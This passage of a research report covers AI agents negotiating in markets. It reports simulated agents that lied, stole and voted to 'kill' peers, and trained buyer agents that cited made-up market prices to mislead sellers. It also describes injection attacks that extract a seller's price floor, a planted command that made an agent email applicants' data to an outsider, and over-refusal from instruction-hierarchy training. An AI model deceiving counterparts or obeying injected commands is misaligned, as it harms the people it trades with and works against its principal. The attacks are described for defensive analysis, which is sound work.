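Emergence, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, has studied agents living together in simulated towns. Its September 2026 experiment lasted 16 days and used models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Barkley (2026) counts seven towns in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, while Angelo (2026) counts eight simulations in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*. The researchers disrupted the towns with phishing attacks and misinformation. One false report claimed that lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world, according to the Bulgarian news article *Нова притеснителна симулация*.

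Barkley reports that agents accepted each other's false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. This resembles the smear on Microsoft's network, but the news accounts don't include the rates or comparison runs that would show how often it happened or why.

An earlier Emergence study, from May 2026, is more relevant to the claim about safe agents and unsafe systems. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* describes five towns with ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed them. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded violence in their own town, but committed theft and intimidation in the mixed one.

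The Claude agents may have copied or retaliated against neighbours running on other models. In the single-model towns, Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes, and all ten were dead within four days. But if there was only one town of each kind, chance could explain the difference, since early events can greatly change how a small town develops. Repeating the mixed town several times, with different numbers of Claude agents, would be a better test. Emergence concludes that safeguards inside models can't be enough and recommends a separate safety layer. It builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

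### Trials with real goods

Few trials have involved real goods. Anthropic's staff market did, but it had no runs with hostile agents or added pressure, as Wang and colleagues note when comparing it with their own simulation.

The *Wall Street Journal* reporters deliberately tricked an agent running a vending machine, but they were people, not agents. Neither trial shows what a hostile agent would do in a market of agents where losses are real.

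Companies that run such markets already track disputes, refunds and prices, and could learn more from these records than from another simulation. Comparing buyers who use agents with similar buyers who don't would show whether agents are losing money, though not whether manipulation is the cause.

### Courts, ratings and repeat custom

One objection is that these simulations omit most of what keeps human markets honest. A real seller who promises the same chair to two buyers gets bad reviews, loses customers and may be taken to court. An agent told to exploit strangers for a week faces none of this. The objection has some force, since the earlier break-even calculation showed that repeat business makes injections less worthwhile.

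The objection is only partly right about ratings, because several of these markets had them. Agents in BazaarBench could rate and report each other. On Microsoft's network, low scores restricted an agent's access to tools. The smear there showed how an attacker can turn a reputation system against an honest member.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ratings more directly. GPT-4o agents sold goods of high or low quality to other GPT-4o agents. Buyers saw a seller's ratings and its claim about quality, but learned the true quality only after paying. In a second version, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit the seller lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and the claim was false.

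| What the seller does | Profit per item with ratings only | Profit if the buyer challenges a warranted item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$2 |

Let *c* be the chance that a buyer challenges a false warranted claim. The seller makes $6 from the lie but loses an $8 deposit if a buyer challenges it, so the seller's expected profit is 6 − 8*c* dollars. Lying earns less than selling high quality honestly once *c* is above one quarter, so buyers don't need to challenge every sale.

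With ratings alone, the average run had 45.8 false sales out of 357, or about 13 percent. With warrants available, it had 14 out of about 462, or 3 percent. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, and false sales varied widely between runs, but the difference in buyers' gains is large even allowing for that.

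Ratings have a known weakness at the end of a seller's career, when bad reviews can no longer hurt future sales. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the final rounds, though the question may have suggested the idea. The same weakness arises whenever an agent can easily abandon its account and open a new one, and many sellers planned to do that too.

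Courts are least useful for the small, fast trades in these simulations. Few buyers would sue over a $150 vacuum cleaner, and a victim may not know whom to sue, since an attack can pass through an agent whose principal knows nothing about it, as the onboarding attack did. A supplier that loses a large contract to a planted instruction is in a much better position to sue, because it knows the other firm, has the transcript and can afford a lawyer.

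Leaving out the passage of time can also make simulated markets look too safe. Bansal and colleagues point out that no agent in their market learned from earlier trades. In a real market, attackers would learn which messages work, and honest traders would learn whom to avoid. Which side would learn faster is unknown and probably depends on the market. Two firms that trade every quarter have time to build trust and a reason to protect it, unlike strangers who trade once through new accounts. The simulations are therefore a better guide to one-time trades between strangers than to repeated trades between firms.

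## Protecting an agent from its counterpart

A seller dealing with a stranger can't rely on the prospect of future business to keep the other agent honest. The seller can give its own agent better instructions, choose a model trained to resist manipulation, or put software around the model that limits the losses from a mistake. The market's operator can, for example, check who is behind an account or reverse a sale, which a single trader can't do.

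### Instructions in the prompt

Adding a few sentences to the system prompt takes almost no effort. In SocialReasoning-Bench (May 2026), Microsoft measured the effect by testing four models, each with two prompts. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools. The defensive prompt added instructions to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome for the agent's principal.

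In the calendar task, an agent manages one day of its principal's calendar and answers another agent's request for a meeting. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its principal values each time slot, and the other side's preferences are the exact reverse. At least three slots are open on both calendars, but the first request always has a conflict. In the marketplace task, the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's ceiling. Talks last at most ten rounds.

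Microsoft scores due diligence as well as the outcome, because an agent that accepts the first offer without reading it can still get a good result by luck. The due diligence score is the share of an agent's decisions that match those of a simple program written to behave like a competent advocate. The program gathers information before acting, opens with a position that favours its principal, and concedes only when better options have run out.

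Gemini 3 Flash combined a good outcome with good diligence in 90 percent of calendar tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 63 percent. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 did badly on both measures in 95 percent of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently in roughly 90 percent of marketplace tasks and still got poor prices. An agent counts as diligent if it matches the program in half its decisions, so it could make several sensible counteroffers and still get a poor price by accepting an offer near its ceiling.

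The defensive prompt helped GPT-5.4 most, adding 0.21 to its calendar score and 0.12 to its marketplace score. For a buyer negotiating over the $40 of surplus in the chair sale, the 0.12 gain is worth $4.80. GPT-4.1's scores barely changed. The prompt is worth adding, but it left most of the marketplace surplus with the seller.

Warnings against injected instructions are also unreliable. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested three kinds of warning on four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in some settings the warnings did no better than having none. A filter that screened incoming text reduced successful attacks much more consistently. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found that telling a model to distrust a passage can work well for some models and tasks. The results are probably uneven because a warning is just more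 text in the same stream as the attack.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Role tags mark which text should take priority, and developers can train a model to respect that ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024 as an "instruction hierarchy". The training has three steps:

1. Developers rank the sources of text, usually with the provider's safety policies above the system prompt and tool results at the bottom.
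2. They generate conversations in which text from a lower level contradicts an instruction from a higher one.
3. They train the model to give the answer that respects the higher level.

A training example for bargaining might put a seller's secret minimum price in the system prompt and have the buyer order the model to reveal it. The correct response is to refuse and make a counteroffer. The training also needs harmless requests, such as a buyer asking for delivery, or the model may learn to refuse everything a counterpart asks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats such over-refusal as a drawback to weigh against better handling of conflicting instructions.

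The ranking also depends on how the agent's software labels the counterpart's messages. If they arrive as user messages, a seller's agent may give the buyer's orders the same weight as the seller's. Labelling them as tool results should give them the lowest rank, but this can backfire. The paper on mock tool calls suggests that a model may learn to trust tool results too much because search results and program outputs are usually correct during training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations in which proprietary models followed a low-ranked request over the system prompt.

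OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, a model it rewards for finding successful attacks. OpenAI reports that in a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working injection in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. An automated attacker can therefore supply training examples that people would miss.

### How often injections now succeed

Injections succeed much less often against the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the model may do worse against an attacker that uses different methods.

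The table shows how often at least one of an attacker's 15 attempts succeeded in testing by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
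|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Luna was the easiest of the three GPT-5.6 models to attack in Gray Swan's test, but the hardest in OpenAI's own. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the success rates of indirect attacks in OpenAI's test as 2.94 percent for Luna, 3.32 percent for Terra and 3.77 percent for Sol. A principal choosing between models can't assume that the one that does best in a single test will also best resist a hostile buyer.

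The effect of persistence also varies. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time in Gray Swan's test. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 20 percent, apparently because some targets resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. When Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded on 17.8 percent of first attempts and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1 percent, and that the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

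These tests plant commands in material such as emails, web pages and files. A negotiating agent has to answer its counterpart, and a command to name its lowest price looks much like an ordinary bargaining question. Injection may therefore work more often in negotiations than these rates suggest. Schneier thinks preventing it is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

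### Training a model to bargain

A model that ignores injected commands can still reveal its limit unprompted or give in to ordinary pressure. Hua and colleagues tried to correct this with SocialRL, a method for training models on negotiations. They applied it to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is very small by current standards.

The six training tasks were two about dividing goods, a second-hand sale based on Craigslist listings, a job contract with five terms, and adapted versions of Microsoft's calendar and marketplace tasks. After each negotiation, the model received one score for its principal's result and none for its individual moves. For the two price tasks, the researchers first trained it to imitate examples of good bargaining, because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer and reinforcement learning can't reward a move that a model never makes.

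| Model | Average score across six tasks |
|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 0.389 |
| 4B model trained on all six tasks | 0.627 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 |

Before training on the marketplace task, the buyer revealed its ceiling or budget in 62 percent of its opening messages. Training almost eliminated this expensive mistake and lowered the buyer's average opening offer from 96 to 36 percent of its ceiling. In one Craigslist example, with a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190.

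The marketplace scores don't generalize to Microsoft's original benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored near zero on the original and 0.804 on the adapted version, so task design and the choice of counterpart strongly affect the score.

The training had other drawbacks. Buyers in the Craigslist task learned to cite market prices that nobody had given them, which protects the principal's money by misleading the seller. Skills also interfered with each other. Training only on the calendar task lowered the model's Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167, and the combined model did well partly because the researchers chose the task order carefully.

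When Hua and colleagues asked the untrained model to write down what its counterpart wanted and how it would respond to the next move, the average score on four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model on examples of such reasoning raised the score to 0.546. These results help explain why prompts have limited effects, since an instruction to think strategically is of little use to a model that predicts its counterpart badly. Hua and colleagues did not test SocialRL against injections, so a trained agent might hold firm on price and still obey a forged notice.

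### Keeping the limit in code

A program can enforce a price limit regardless of how the model interprets a message. To accept an offer, the seller's agent sends the completed contract form to the program, which blocks any price below the limit, such as $60. The buyer's messages can't influence the program because it reads only the form. AgenticPay already has a similar check.

Checking the price alone isn't enough when a contract has other terms. At $63 with delivery, the chair passes a $60 check, but delivery costs the seller $5, so the deal loses $2. The program has to compare the price with the cost of the whole contract:

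minimum price = 60 + 5 (if delivery is included) + 12 (if returns are included)

With both extras, the minimum is $77. This check doesn't cover promises made outside the form, such as two years of free repairs, so both sides need to agree that only the form is binding.

Such a check doesn't stop the agent from revealing its floor. The principal can prevent that leak by leaving the floor out of the prompt and giving the agent a target of, say, $80, so that an injection can extract only the target.

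Hiding the floor creates a new problem if the agent accepts every offer the program allows, because a patient buyer can bid $50, then $51, and so on until the program accepts $60. To prevent this, the program could start with a minimum of $85 and lower it slowly over a fixed number of rounds, never going below the floor. This would move some of the bargaining from the model into fixed rules. Experiments would have to show whether the better protection is worth the loss of flexibility.

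### Restricting what the agent reads

A marketplace could let agents exchange only forms with fields for price, delivery and returns. An injected command doesn't fit in a field that accepts only numbers. But a buyer couldn't explain why it needs a chair by Friday, or suggest a term the form's designer hadn't thought of.

Two models can divide the work so that one of them still reads ordinary prose. CaMeL, a security design based on this idea, has a privileged model that reads only trusted instructions and a quarantined model that reads strangers' text but has no tools. Applied to the chair, it could work as follows:

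1. The privileged model reads the seller's instructions and writes a short program that says how to answer offers of different sizes.
2. The quarantined model reads the buyer's message and reports the price and the requested terms.
3. The program uses that report to choose a reply, and the separate price check examines the actual contract before the agent accepts.

A command to reveal the seller's floor price reaches only the quarantined model, which has no access to that price. The command could still make that model misreport the offer, so the price check should use the contract itself. The arrangement also makes the agent less flexible, because a buyer's message can select a branch of the seller's program but can't add one. If the program has no branch for trading delivery against a later payment, the agent can't make that trade.

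The protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted a command in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the command as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent included it in its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

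Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a wider test with five models, injections succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected individually, and 0.0 percent with separate channels. The extra protection made the agents somewhat less able to finish their tasks, though the effect on the strongest models was small. All these agents worked for the same principal, so the nearest equivalent in a negotiation is a seller's agent that forwards the buyer's delivery request to the seller's own shipping agent.

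### Signing and screening messages

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four protections in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. They ran it on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 messages each and used the highest success rate among the three models.

One protection attaches two things to each message: a cryptographic signature, so the recipient can verify who sent it, and a record of which agents contributed to it. Another screens messages for unexpected formats, excessive length and text that looks like a command. The system also gives each agent access only to the tools it needs, and a monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded at each entry point.

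| Protection | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Screening | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that all four protections together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. Weighting the last row by the number of attacks in each group gives about 3.2 percent, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong, though the reduction is large either way. The protections added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, and screening wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of messages.

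Signing messages would help much less against a hostile counterpart. Paul and Nandy's attacker could plant text but didn't control any agent, so it couldn't produce a valid signature. A hostile buyer, however, can sign the instructions it injects. Checking signatures would expose a message falsely attributed to the marketplace, but not a command the buyer sends under its own name.

Screening has a different problem in bargaining, because much of what an honest negotiator writes is requests. "Send me your best price by Friday" is phrased as an instruction, and a screen trained on financial documents might block it. A screen that lets such requests through will also miss some attacks.

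The attack messages were also fixed before the final test, while a real attacker can adjust them. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested an attacker that could rewrite its text up to five times after seeing the answers of a medical system with several agents. The attacker reached its target in 54 to 84 percent of cases without the proposed defence and in 27 to 35 percent with it. A counterpart in a negotiation gets similar feedback from every reply.

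### Identity, records and liability

A marketplace that links every account to a verified person or firm makes several attacks harder. In the false audit on Microsoft's network, the links would have shown the agent that all three accounts belonged to one person. Sellers also couldn't escape bad ratings by opening new accounts. But honest traders also lose some privacy and may have to wait for approval.

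Records are useful because a victim may not know that anything went wrong. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) point out that people tend to see only an agent's final response, which can hide a successful injection. A seller who sees only "sold for $60" learns nothing about the message that lowered the price, but a record of the full exchange would include it.

An auditor should start with the messages and contracts that the other side received, because an agent's private reasoning is a less dependable record. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

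Whether a deal obtained by injection should bind the principal is harder to settle. The buyer can argue that the seller chose the agent, gave it authority to accept offers, and should bear the losses from its mistakes. Trade would also be difficult if nobody could rely on an agent's acceptance. The seller can reply that this buyer had no reason to rely on the acceptance, because the buyer wrote the text that displaced the seller's instructions. That reply is strong when the buyer forged a notice from the marketplace, but weak when the buyer asked an ordinary question and the agent revealed the seller's minimum price.

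The answer affects whether injection pays. In the earlier calculation, a successful injection gains the buyer $40, compared with $20 from honest bargaining. Suppose the marketplace or a court later reverses a share *u* of such sales and leaves the buyer with nothing. A successful injection is then worth on average

40(1 − *u*)

This is less than $20 when *u* is above one half, so the buyer would do better to bargain honestly, even if injections always worked and never drove a seller away. A fine would lower that threshold. But the power to reverse sales also gives sellers who regret a deal a reason to call an innocent message an injection, so whoever judges the claim needs a complete transcript that neither side can edit.

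Responsibility is also unclear when a buyer's agent injects instructions without being told to. Microsoft compares AI agents with lawyers, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality, and argues that AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards. Those duties protect the client, so a seller harmed by a buyer's agent needs a different rule, one that makes either the buyer or the company that supplied the agent answerable to the seller.

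### What caution costs

A suspicious agent can lose good deals. These agents are more useful than older trading software largely because they can use language freely, and restricting them to fixed forms would remove that advantage. In Anthropic's staff market, for example, two agents arranged a day with a dog, which no form would have had a field for.

An agent loses the most from caution when it walks away at every suspicion. If code enforces the chair's $60 floor, a successful injection can at worst reduce the seller's gain to zero, which is also what the seller gets by walking away. Walking away therefore protects nothing in that sale, and it gives up the $20 the seller could have earned by ignoring the command and selling at $80.

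False alarms add to the cost. A screen with a 2.3 percent error rate has about a 15 percent chance of flagging at least one of seven honest messages, if errors are independent. If each false alarm ended the talks, the seller would lose an average of $3 per negotiation, compared with 40 cents if every buyer tried an injection and 2 percent succeeded. An agent that doubts a message should continue the talks and ask the buyer to put the offer on a form.

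Walking away can still help deter injections. Under the earlier break-even rule for an even split, if injections succeed 2 percent of the time, sellers can make them unprofitable by leaving just over 2 percent of the negotiations in which buyers inject. As models get better at resisting injections, sellers can deter buyers from trying them while losing fewer deals.

SocialRL provides some evidence on firmness, as distinct from suspicion. The table shows how calendar negotiations ended for a model trained only on the marketplace task and for one trained on the calendar task. Its figures can be derived from the published rates because an unbooked meeting scores zero.

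| Result | Before calendar training | After calendar training |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 8% | 26% |
| Meeting at the principal's worst available time | 55% | 9% |
| Meeting at a time in between | 21% | 27% |
| Meeting at the principal's best available time | 16% | 38% |

The trained agent booked fewer meetings, but most of the lost ones were probably worth little to its principal. Its average score was higher, 0.540 compared with 0.268, even with every missed meeting counted as zero. A principal who urgently needs a meeting might still prefer an agent that books more of them. In the task where campers divide supplies, training made the agent both firmer and more polite. The share of messages with firm commitments rose from 1 to 11 percent, and the share of polite messages rose from 16 to 59 percent.

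Restricting agents' language can keep them from finding the best trade when nobody planned for it. The immediate loss may be small, because today's agents often miss even the trades already available to them, as the unclaimed surplus in AgenticPay showed, but it will grow as agents improve. For routine purchases, a form with a handful of terms probably captures most of the available value. For a large or unusual contract, the agents can negotiate in prose while a person reads the final terms and keeps the authority to sign.
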